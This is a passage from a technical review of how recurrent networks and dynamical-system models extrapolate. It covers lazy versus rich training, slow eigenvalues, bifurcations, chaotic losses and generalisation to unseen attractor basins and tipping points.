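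When d̂ = 1 and the teacher's response is 0.99ʲ, three training elements give a mean of 0.99 and a mean square of 0.9801. The variance is 0.9801 − 0.99² = 0, so the student puts all its weight on the eigenvalue 0.99. Even a student with 1,000 states, trained on sequences no longer than three, therefore has the correct response of 0.37 at lag 100. Without balance, some weights could be negative, so zero variance would no longer force all the eigenvalues that matter to be equal, and the argument would fail.

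The length requirement is nearly the weakest possible, since for any d̂ there are two different balanced teachers whose responses agree for the first 2d̂ − 1 entries and then diverge. The guarantee for approximate fits is much weaker, because the proof requires a loss of order ε^(4d̂(q−1)) to match the first q entries within ε. Ignoring constants, that is a loss of 10⁻⁴⁰ to match 11 entries of a one-dimensional teacher within 0.1. The models in the experiments were trained far less exactly and still extrapolated, so this bound is probably very loose.

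With a five-dimensional teacher and a 40-dimensional student, the extrapolation error was high when training sequences were shorter than about ten elements and low when they were longer. Students with 100 or 200 dimensions behaved similarly. The threshold also appeared when the researchers dropped the symmetry and balance conditions and trained with Adam on a teacher that delays its input. With a ten-dimensional teacher, a student trained on 18 elements became inaccurate soon after step 18, whereas one trained on 20 stayed accurate far beyond its training length. GRUs with 100 units, learning from a ten-unit GRU, needed training sequences about four times as long as the teacher's dimension, instead of twice. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this difference.

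Practical networks do not start exactly balanced, but those with small random weights become nearly balanced early in training. While all the weights are tiny, the difference between B and C transposed shrinks exponentially and their sum grows at the same rate. The proof covers students with more than 20 states, and the result holds with probability at least 0.75. With a larger initial scale, students needed longer training sequences to extrapolate well. Large initial weights also push a network towards the lazy regime, so in this setting time extrapolation was better where training was less lazy.

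Cohen-Karlik and colleagues see no formal contradiction with the short-memory result. They argue that Emami and colleagues assume a stable teacher whose response fades exponentially, in which case a low-dimensional state and a short memory coincide. Where the two conflict, they argue, gradient descent finds the low-dimensional state. The training regime probably matters at least as much, because Emami and colleagues' limit on learning long lags comes from the lazy, infinitely wide student and does not depend on the teacher having a short memory. The student in the extrapolation theorem has finite width and, in practice, starts near zero, so its weights change greatly relative to their initial size. The theorem's proof does not rely on the weights staying close to initialisation.

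### A six per cent change that lengthens memory seventyfold

Relative movement can also be small while the memory changes completely. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 transition matrix A with independent random entries and spectral radius 0.5 has entries of typical size 0.016. Its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean length of the list of all entries) is √250, or about 15.8. Let u be the unit vector whose entries all equal 1/√1000. Adding 0.99uuᵀ to A raises every entry by about 0.001.

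The added matrix has rank one, so it acts on only one direction of the state. Its Frobenius norm is 0.99, about 6% of the norm of A, but the new matrix has an eigenvalue near 0.99, far outside the original disc of radius 0.5. At this size the random entries shift the eigenvalue by roughly 0.02, so the added term must be adjusted slightly to make it exactly 0.99. A signal that halves at each step falls to 37% of its size in about 1.4 steps, while at an eigenvalue of 0.99 this takes about 100 steps.

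The linearised model captures almost none of this. The table gives the response when B = u and C = uᵀ for a very large matrix, where random fluctuations vanish.

| Lag | Before the change | Linearised prediction | True response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

The response at lag 2 passes through the added term twice, so it is proportional to 0.99², and longer lags involve higher powers. A first-order approximation drops all of these terms. The linearised model therefore retains an input for one step, while the real network retains it for about a hundred.

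Widening the network makes the relative change smaller without changing the outcome. With a million units, the random matrix has a Frobenius norm of 500 and the norm of the same added term is only 0.2% of that, yet the memory still lasts about 100 steps. The Frobenius norm is a poor guide here because it combines the random matrix's effects in all directions, while the added term acts in only one. The random matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 1 and the added term by at most 0.99, so by this measure the change is about as large as the matrix itself.

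Truly lazy training would not produce this change. In the wide limit that Emami and colleagues studied, the normalised transition matrix moves by order 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 units, which is far too little to create an eigenvalue of 0.99. A small relative displacement can therefore occur both in lazy training and when training completely changes what an RNN remembers.

### How gradient descent creates a slow eigenvalue

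Training can find such rank-one changes by itself. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained linear RNNs to add up a stream of random inputs while gradually forgetting old ones. The target response after time t is e^(−c*t), so the memory lasts about 1/c*. Their networks run in continuous time, and an eigenvalue λ of the recurrent weights produces a response that decays at rate 1 − λ.

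When the initial weights are small, learning has two phases. First, the input and output weights line up with each other, and a rank-one term grows in the recurrent weights along their shared direction. Then one eigenvalue leaves the "bulk", the disc that contains the eigenvalues of the random initial matrix, and moves to 1 − c* (0.8 in a network of 250 units with c* = 0.2), where the network reproduces the target. Three numbers were enough to describe this second phase: the sizes of the input and output weights along the shared direction, and the position of the eigenvalue. The loss can plateau for a long time and then fall sharply as the slow eigenvalue approaches its target.

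With large initial weights, or with a large output scale and a learning rate reduced to match, the eigenvalues hardly move. The network instead combines the time scales that the random matrix already contains. Bordelon and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide network can learn the target lazily only if

1 − σ < c* < 1 + σ

where σ is the radius of the initial disc, which must be below 1 for stability. At σ = 0.5, the longest memory that lazy training can reach is 2 units of time. A memory of 100 units needs σ above 0.99, at the very edge of instability. In finite networks, the weights moved further as the target eigenvalue crossed the edge of the disc, though the transition was gradual.

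The network can solve the task with a single slow eigenvalue, but a long chain of units that pass the signal along can also approximate the target, with an error that falls exponentially with the size of the network. Gradient descent and the small initial weights lead to the low-dimensional solution. However, the theory assumes unlimited data and measures the error over all future times, so it explains how a long memory forms but does not test extrapolation from short sequences. It also does not yet describe how the escaping eigenvalues collide and separate when the target combines several time scales.

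According to *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (2026), when there is noise inside the network, the recurrent weights still settle into a rank-one form, but the input and output weights follow different paths even when they start at the same value. The balance that the extrapolation theorem relies on therefore may not hold in a noisy network.

### What makes recurrent training lazy or rich

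How far an RNN's tangent features move depends on the initial weights and on properties of the task, including sequence length. In *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025) computed the neural tangent kernel of finite linear RNNs before and after training on sequences of one to eight steps. The kernel moved further on longer sequences, and it moved substantially even from fairly large initial weights. Lazy training remained possible with larger weights or greater width. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) also uses the kernel to measure how much a recurrent network has changed, not as a fixed approximation to the network.

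Some preference for recent inputs remains outside the lazy regime. In the model that Proca and colleagues analysed, each independent direction of the state has one recurrent weight b, and the gradient from an input i steps before the end includes a factor of bⁱ. If b starts below 1, the network learns the effect of recent inputs first. When the last input alone predicts most of the output and no exact fit exists, training can push b to nearly 0, so that direction keeps almost no memory of earlier inputs.

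Their experiments on adding up inputs also show a limit that no training regime can remove. After training on sequences of four elements, networks that had learned to output the sum were accurate on sequences of up to 100, but networks that had learned to output the mean were not. The latter had learned to add up the inputs and multiply by ¼, which gives 25 times the correct mean on a sequence of 100. The correct multiplier depends on the sequence length, but a linear RNN applies the same one at every length.

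The structure of the initial weights, as well as their size, affects how lazy training is. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2023), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, initialised RNNs with recurrent matrices of different rank but equal overall magnitude, and trained them on simulated decision and memory tasks and on handwritten digits read one piece at a time. Low-rank matrices led to larger changes in the weights, hidden activity and tangent kernel than high-rank ones, at comparable training loss. Initial matrices modelled on biological circuits, including one derived from electron-microscope maps of real connections, had a lower effective rank than ordinary random matrices and led to richer learning.

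A low-rank matrix responds strongly in only a few directions. In a high-dimensional space, a few random directions are almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the ones a task needs, so training has to create the missing ones. If the low-rank matrix already matches the task, training can be lazy. Liu and colleagues showed this in an RNN whose initial weights came from a trained network. Their theorem covers two-layer linear feed-forward networks and an average over many tasks, so the evidence for RNNs is experimental. They did not test how the initial rank affects generalisation.

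In recurrent networks, the size of the output weights acts much like the output scale α in feed-forward networks. *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits* describes a finding by Schuessler and others that changing this size moves the networks between a lazy regime, in which the recurrent part serves as a fixed reservoir of signals, and a rich regime, in which training restructures the recurrent weights.

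Measures of change can still miss differences that exist before training. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* repeated the comparison of initial ranks using manifold capacity, its measure of category separation. Low-rank and high-rank networks can differ in capacity at initialisation, so a network that changes more during training does not necessarily end up with better features.

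## Non-linear dynamical models: small parameter changes and unseen behaviour

Unlike a linear RNN, a non-linear recurrent model can have several separate resting states that each attract nearby states, so that where the model ends up depends on where it starts. A small change in the weights can create or remove such resting states, so the linearised model can be badly wrong even when the weights have barely moved. A model can also fit all its training data and still behave wrongly from starting points that the data do not cover.

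### One-step prediction and free-running simulation

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds models of dynamical systems from measurements. Suppose y(t) is the temperature of a room at time t and u(t) is the power of its heater. A common type of model, called ARX (autoregressive with exogenous input), predicts the next temperature from recent temperatures and heater settings. For example,

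ŷ(t+1) = f(y(t), y(t−1), u(t+1), u(t))

where f may be a neural network. To predict one step further ahead, the model needs y(t+1), which nobody has measured yet, so it uses its own prediction ŷ(t+1) instead. After a few more steps, all the temperatures it uses are its own predictions. This is free-running simulation.

One-step prediction is an ordinary regression problem. Each list of recent values is an input and the next value is its target, so the results on fixed features, kernels and minimum-norm solutions largely carry over, although neighbouring examples overlap and the classical bounds assume independent ones. In simulation, the model applies f repeatedly to its own output, and errors can compound as they do in an RNN. Suppose the true system is y(t+1) = 0.98y(t) and the model has learned 1.02 instead of 0.98. Its one-step prediction is off by 4% of the current value. But starting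 from 1, the true value after 100 steps is 0.13, and the simulated value is 7.2.

### Fixed features in system identification

Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues (2023) show in *Deep networks for system identification* that double descent appears in one-step prediction. They trained an ARX model on 100 noisy data points generated from a non-linear system. The model computed m random wave-shaped functions of the recent values, and training adjusted only their weights. It was therefore a linear model with fixed random features, like a linearised network but with different features. When several weight settings fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm.

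As m grew, the test error first followed the classical U shape. It was high near m = 100, where the model could just fit the training data, and then fell again. The norm of the weights also fell as features were added beyond that point, which is consistent with the closeness argument. However, the lowest test error came at an intermediate norm rather than the smallest one.

Simulation can fail even when the one-step predictor looks sound. Pillonetto and colleagues fitted a model with a cubic polynomial kernel to the Silverbox benchmark, which consists of recordings from an electronic circuit that imitates a mass on a stiffening spring. When they ran the model on its own outputs, the simulation diverged after a few time steps, probably because cubic polynomials grow steeply outside the range of the training data. A simulated value slightly outside that range can therefore push the next one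 much further out.

They made the long simulations accurate by training a chain of 500 kernel predictors, one for each forecast distance, with each predictor trained on the outputs of the earlier ones. They kept the same kernel and penalty strength. The kernel was therefore flexible enough for the task, and the original failure came from training the model on measured values and then running it on its own predictions.

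A minimum-norm fit can also fail when the input signal changes. In another experiment, Pillonetto and colleagues estimated an impulse response with 1,000 entries from 200 noisy measurements. Each measurement was the sum of the entries up to a random position, plus noise. They compared an exact minimum-norm fit with a carefully tuned penalised fit that used the same prior knowledge. The two predicted new sums of the same kind about equally well. When the test input was random noise instead, the penalised fit often still did well, but the minimum-norm fit was much worse. Predicting the response to random noise requires the individual entries, which are differences between neighbouring sums. An exact fit turns small measurement errors in those sums into large errors in the differences.

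Zancato and Chiuso (2021), in *A novel Deep Neural Network architecture for non-linear system identification*, found that over-parameterised networks can fail even at one-step prediction. Plain networks with more parameters than training examples overfitted severely when trained on 10,000 points from each of four simulated systems. Zancato and Chiuso then built a network of similar size from blocks, each with about 41,000 parameters and a short window of the past as input, and added a penalty that made blocks reading older data count for less. This design assumes fading memory, meaning that the influence of old inputs dies away. A second penalty kept each block's weight matrices close to orthogonal, which limits the block's complexity.

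The table gives typical one-step test errors on the most complex of the four systems. The noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.14, so no model can have a lower error than that on average.

| Training points | Kernel method | Structured network without the block penalty | Structured network with the block penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
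| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | too costly | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With 400 points, the structured network without the block penalty had a training error of 0.02, far below the noise level, so it had fitted much of the noise. The kernel method did best on small data sets, as in the earlier results on small tabular data. These results are evidence against the idea that over-parameterised networks generalise without help. However, Zancato and Chiuso did not measure whether their plain networks trained lazily, so it remains unclear whether lazily trained networks would generalise without help.

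### A small weight change that creates two stable states

A bifurcation is a change in the kind of long-run behaviour a system has, caused by a small change in one of its parameters. The simplest recurrent example has one unit and no input:

x → tanh(wx)

For small x, tanh(wx) is close to wx. If w is 0.99, every starting state decays to 0. If w is 1.01, small states grow instead. For larger states, the flattening of tanh outweighs this growth, so the state settles where the two effects balance, at about 0.17 for positive starting states and −0.17 for negative ones. The table shows how the state changes from a start of 0.5.

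| Steps | w = 0.99 | w = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.183 |
| 1,000 | 0.000007 | 0.172 |

After one step, the two models differ by less than 0.01, so a little noise in one-step training data would hide the difference. After 1,000 steps, one model's state no longer shows where it started, while the other's still shows whether the starting state was positive or negative.

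The linearised model does not predict this change. At w = 0.99, the state has almost vanished after 1,000 steps, so its derivative with respect to w is tiny. Linearising there therefore predicts a state of about 0.0001 at w = 1.01, while the actual state is 0.172.

Derivatives can also be misleadingly large. Just above w = 1, the resting state is approximately √(3(w − 1)), which has infinite slope at w = 1. Raising w from 1 to 1.0001 moves the resting state by about 0.017, roughly 170 times the change in the weight. A gradient step that is a sensible size away from the bifurcation can therefore be far too large near it.

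In a larger network, a very small relative displacement can produce the same change, as in the rank-one example for linear RNNs. If a network of 1,000 tanh units already has a slow eigenvalue at 0.99, a rank-one change with a norm of about 0.02 moves it to 1.01, and a pair of resting states appears. That change is smaller than the roughly 0.03 by which lazy training moves the transition matrix of a linear RNN of this width. A network that starts close enough to a bifurcation could therefore cross it while staying near its initialisation, although the linearised model would no longer describe the network.

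### Training losses on chaotic data

In a chaotic system, the state stays within bounds but nearby trajectories separate exponentially. If the distance between two trajectories doubles at each step, then after 20 steps a difference of one millionth grows to about 1. The final state's sensitivity to the weights grows similarly, so each extra step roughly halves the range of weight changes over which a linear approximation is accurate. Since the state stays bounded, a loss that compares long simulations with the data must rise and fall many times within a small range of weights.

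Haderlein, Peterson and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Overparameterisation in State Reconstruction*, illustrate this with the Hénon map, a chaotic system that follows the rule

x(t+1) = 1 − 1.4x(t)² + 0.2x(t−1)

They generated a series, treated its first value as unknown, and tried to recover it by simulating forwards from guesses within 0.01 of the true value. They plotted the loss for series of 30 and 300 steps and concluded that, for a long enough series, a search would probably stop at a false minimum, even though the rule is known exactly and only the first value is unknown.

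In their main experiments, Haderlein and colleagues made the problem easier by adding unknowns. They treated every state in the series as a separate unknown and penalised any mismatch between each state and the one the rule predicts from the states before it, which replaces one long simulation with 300 short steps. They then compared three versions, which used the true parameters of the rule, estimated them as constants, or allowed them to vary slightly from step to step. For the Hénon map, these versions had 300, 303 and 1,200 unknowns respectively, for 300 measurements.

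Gradient descent from random starting values found good solutions in all ten trials with 303 unknowns and in all ten with 1,200, but got stuck in several trials with 300. On the Ikeda map, another chaotic system, only the version with the most unknowns came close to the truth, and it did so in six of ten trials. That version also came closest on a third system, the Chialvo map.

These results support the idea that extra unknowns help gradient descent avoid poor minima. They are weaker evidence about generalisation, because Haderlein and colleagues assumed that the form of the equations was known and used the method only to recover the states and parameters behind the data. A wide neural network has no such equations built in. The good solutions were also close to the true values, which had no particular relation to the random starting values.

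### Attractors, basins and two measures of error

An attractor is a set of states on which a system settles, such as a resting point, a repeating cycle or a chaotic set. Its basin is the set of starting states that lead to it. A system with several attractors is multistable. For example, the map x → tanh(1.01x) has attractors near 0.17 and −0.17, whose basins are the positive and negative numbers respectively.

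Basins give a natural test of generalisation. A trajectory that starts in one basin never enters another, so if all the training trajectories come from one basin, the data contain no states from the others. Göring, Hess and colleagues studied this problem in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024), for models that aim to reproduce a system's long-run behaviour as well as its next few steps. Only three of the 59 earlier papers they surveyed used multistable systems.

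The squared difference between a true and a simulated trajectory is not a suitable measure of error for chaotic systems, because even a perfect model soon diverges from the data if the starting state is slightly off. It is also a poor test of whether the model has the right attractors. Göring and colleagues therefore defined two other measures, both averaged over starting states throughout the region of interest.

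The statistical error compares how much time the true system and the model spend in different parts of the state space. Both run from each starting state, and the error measures how far one distribution of states would have to shift to match the other. The two trajectories do not have to agree at any particular moment.

The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up with the wrong kind of long-run behaviour. It is based on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby trajectories separate (positive values) or converge (negative values). The model is correct for a starting state if its exponents have the same signs as those of the true system, if the largest exponents differ by less than a tolerance (25% in the experiments), and if the two systems settle close to each other in the state space.

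Göring and colleagues proved that if a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin. If a system has two attractors with equal basins and the model reproduces only one, its topological error is about 0.5.

### Why data from one basin leave the others open

Whether data from one basin determine the rest of the system depends on what the modeller already knows. Göring and colleagues first considered methods such as SINDy, which build the equations of motion from a fixed library of terms, for example x, x² and xy. They proved that a single trajectory is enough to recover the whole system, including the basins it never visits, if the library contains the right terms and the trajectory does not satisfy an equation made up of library terms.

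A trajectory that runs round the circle x² + y² = 1 violates the second condition. The expression x² + y² − 1 is zero at every data point, so the fitted equations can include any multiple of it without increasing the error. SINDy also fails when its library lacks the right terms. When Göring and colleagues left out the cubic term that their test system needed, SINDy recovered the dynamics locally at best.

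Göring and colleagues proved that for flexible models without such a library, such as neural networks, infinitely many models have zero error on the training basins and an error above some fixed positive number elsewhere. Because trajectories never leave their basin, one can alter the equations of motion inside an unvisited basin without affecting any training trajectory. Neither more data from the same basin nor a different loss function helps. The ring of slots that fits short sequences but fails on longer ones is a similar counterexample for linear RNNs.

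The theorem shows that a perfect fit to one basin does not guarantee good behaviour in another. It does not show that training will produce a model that generalises badly, because the algorithm might favour models that generalise well. An argument like the one from closeness to initialisation could therefore still hold. Göring and colleagues tested what ordinary training does.

### What ordinary training does with one basin

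Their main test system was the Duffing oscillator, which follows the equations

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³

Here x is a position and y a velocity. Friction brings the oscillator to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, depending on where it starts. Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of model, 50 times each, on four trajectories from one basin. The models were a piecewise-linear RNN, a neural ODE (a network that outputs the rate of change of the state), and a reservoir computer (an RNN whose random recurrent weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights).

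All three models reproduced the training trajectories but failed to generalise to the other basin. They learned the whole system accurately when trained on data from both basins, so they were flexible enough to represent it. Göring and colleagues used the RNN to look for the cause in the initialisation and the optimisation.

RNNs usually start with small weights, which favour a single attractor. When untrained networks of this kind were run from many starting states, each had exactly one resting point. Larger initial weights produced several attractors or cycles, but these networks were almost impossible to train. The map x → tanh(wx) behaves in the same way, since it has one attractor as long as w is below 1. Small initial weights also favour feature learning, so the networks in these experiments were probably not lazy.

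Göring and colleagues argue that the optimisation matters even more. They took 20 networks that had correctly learned both basins and continued to train each one, 20 times, on data from only one basin. The error on that basin hardly changed, but the statistical error on the other basin rose about 20-fold. They found the same kind of deterioration in two other systems with several chaotic attractors.

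To see why the networks left a good solution, they examined the curvature of the loss around it. The loss curves upwards in some directions in parameter space, is flat in some and curves slightly downwards in others, so the solution is a saddle point. The table gives the average number of directions of each type for networks with 504 parameters.

| Curvature of the loss | Data from both basins | Data from one basin |
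|---|---|---|
| Upwards | 172 | 103 |
| Flat | 182 | 311 |
| Downwards | 150 | 90 |

When the data from the second basin are removed, the loss becomes flat along many parameter directions where it used to rise. The optimiser can then drift along these directions, and the second attractor disappears.

A lazily trained network should behave differently, because in a linearised model gradient descent never moves the parameters along a flat direction, and from an exact fit it does not move them at all. The retrained networks started very near a good fit and moved away from it. One possible reason is that Göring and colleagues trained their RNNs with a variant of Adam, which can take sizeable steps even where the gradient is tiny. The small downward curvature may also have contributed.

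They also compared the minima found by training one set of networks on a single trajectory and another on trajectories from both basins. They measured the width of each minimum by how far the weights could move before the loss on the shared trajectory rose by 5%. The networks that had learned both basins had narrower minima on average. This is the opposite of the usual pattern in image classifiers, where sharper minima tend to generalise worse. Since SGD tends to find wide minima, it may steer RNNs away from solutions that generalise. However, the width of a minimum depends partly on the network's parameterisation. In this RNN, doubling one weight matrix and halving another (with its thresholds) can change the measured width without changing the function.

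These experiments show that common choices of initialisation and optimiser do not lead to models that generalise across basins. They do not test the lazy account directly, because none of the networks was kept in the lazy regime by a large output scale or great width. The networks were also small and not clearly over-parameterised. The RNN for the Duffing oscillator had 1,116 parameters, while four trajectories of two variables over 4,000 time steps contain 32,000 numbers in total. This count overstates the amount of data, because neighbouring points on a smooth trajectory carry nearly the same information.

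### Reservoir computers that found an unseen attractor

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, obtained a different result with reservoir computers on the same Duffing oscillator. They trained a reservoir of 75 units on ten short trajectories from one basin, in some experiments using only the position x. To predict a new trajectory, they fed the reservoir its first ten observations and then let it run on its own outputs. The reservoir reproduced the attractor that was absent from its training data, in the right place, and usually predicted the correct basin for a starting state. Most of its errors were near the boundary between the basins.

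The result depended on how far from the attractors the training trajectories began. When the starting positions and velocities spanned about ±7 or more, training on trajectories from one basin worked as well as training on both. When they spanned only ±4, the reservoir missed the second attractor and produced a false one near x = 1.1.

The Duffing equations suggest that this is because an oscillator released far from the centre has enough energy to swing back and forth past both resting points before it settles. A run that starts at x = 10 and ends at x = −3.16 has to pass x = 3.16 on the way, so the training data contain information about the forces on both sides. The two basins wind around each other without overlapping, so data from one can come close to most of the other.

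This may also help explain why the reservoir computers of Göring and colleagues failed on the same system. Their training trajectories lasted 40 time units. Small swings around a resting point shrink to 1% of their size in about 18 units, so more than half of each trajectory came from an oscillator that had almost stopped moving. Norton and colleagues used only the first 5 units of each trajectory. The two studies also differed in the number of trajectories, reservoir size and reservoir settings, and nobody has separated these effects.

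Norton and colleagues then tried a harder system, a pendulum that swings over three magnets and comes to rest above one of them. Its basins are finely interleaved, so a small error can send the pendulum to the wrong magnet. With 2,500 units and 100 trajectories from a single basin, the reservoir predicted the right magnet in 67% of cases, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the pendulum when the forecast began. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions ended at an attractor that does not exist, although the reservoir turned one of the three resting points into a small cycle.

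A reservoir computer is close in form to a lazily trained RNN, because its recurrent features stay fixed at their random values and training solves a linear problem. Its success is therefore good evidence that a model with fixed random features can generalise to an unseen basin. Norton and colleagues suggest that a preference for small-norm solutions may be responsible, but they leave this to future work. A strict version of that explanation is doubtful, because when there are more training points than weights, there are usually no competing exact fits for the minimum-norm rule to choose between. Each output of the Duffing reservoir had 75 weights and almost 5,000 training points, and each output of the pendulum reservoir had 2,500 weights and about 47,600 points. The small penalty on the weights could still matter in directions that the data barely constrain.

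### Extrapolating across a tipping point

A model may also have to predict what happens when a physical parameter, such as the heating of a fluid, moves beyond the range in the data and the system goes through a bifurcation. In June 2026, members of the group behind the 2024 theorems still called prediction beyond the observed regimes "essentially unresolved". Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, analysed models that learn a whole family of related systems at once. The weights of the model for each system are

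W = W₀ + l·W₁

where W₀ and W₁ are common to the family and l is a number that training assigns to each system. This number often turns out to follow the physical parameter closely, so setting l outside the training range ought to predict new behaviour. In practice, such models usually needed further training on data from the new regime.

Trede and colleagues identified three reasons. First, a physical parameter usually affects only a few interactions, but W₁ can change all the weights. Second, W₁ has 900 entries in a network with 30 units, and data from a narrow range of l leave many of them undetermined. Third, the resulting errors in the weights grow in proportion to l and can produce bifurcations that the real system does not have. In a linear model that starts from zero, gradient descent would leave the undetermined components at zero. For their non-linear models, Trede and colleagues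 restricted the rank of W₁ and added a penalty that pushes its entries towards zero.

Another problem is that a single number controls both where a system rests and how fast it returns there. The map z → wz + h rests at h/(1 − w). With h = 1, changing w from 0.5 to 0.6 slows the return and also moves the resting point from 2 to 2.5, whereas in many physical systems the two change separately. Trede and colleagues therefore gave each system separate numbers for the two effects, an approach they call feature splitting.

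The last problem comes from dividing time into steps. A quantity growing at rate p grows by a factor of e^(0.1p) over a step of 0.1 time units, and this factor is not linear in p. A straight line through the correct factors at p = 1 and p = 2 gives 2.15 at p = 10, where the correct value is 2.72. Trede and colleagues could not remove this error, but they derived a bound on how far a model can extrapolate reliably. With these changes, their models predicted behaviour beyond tipping points without data from the new regime.
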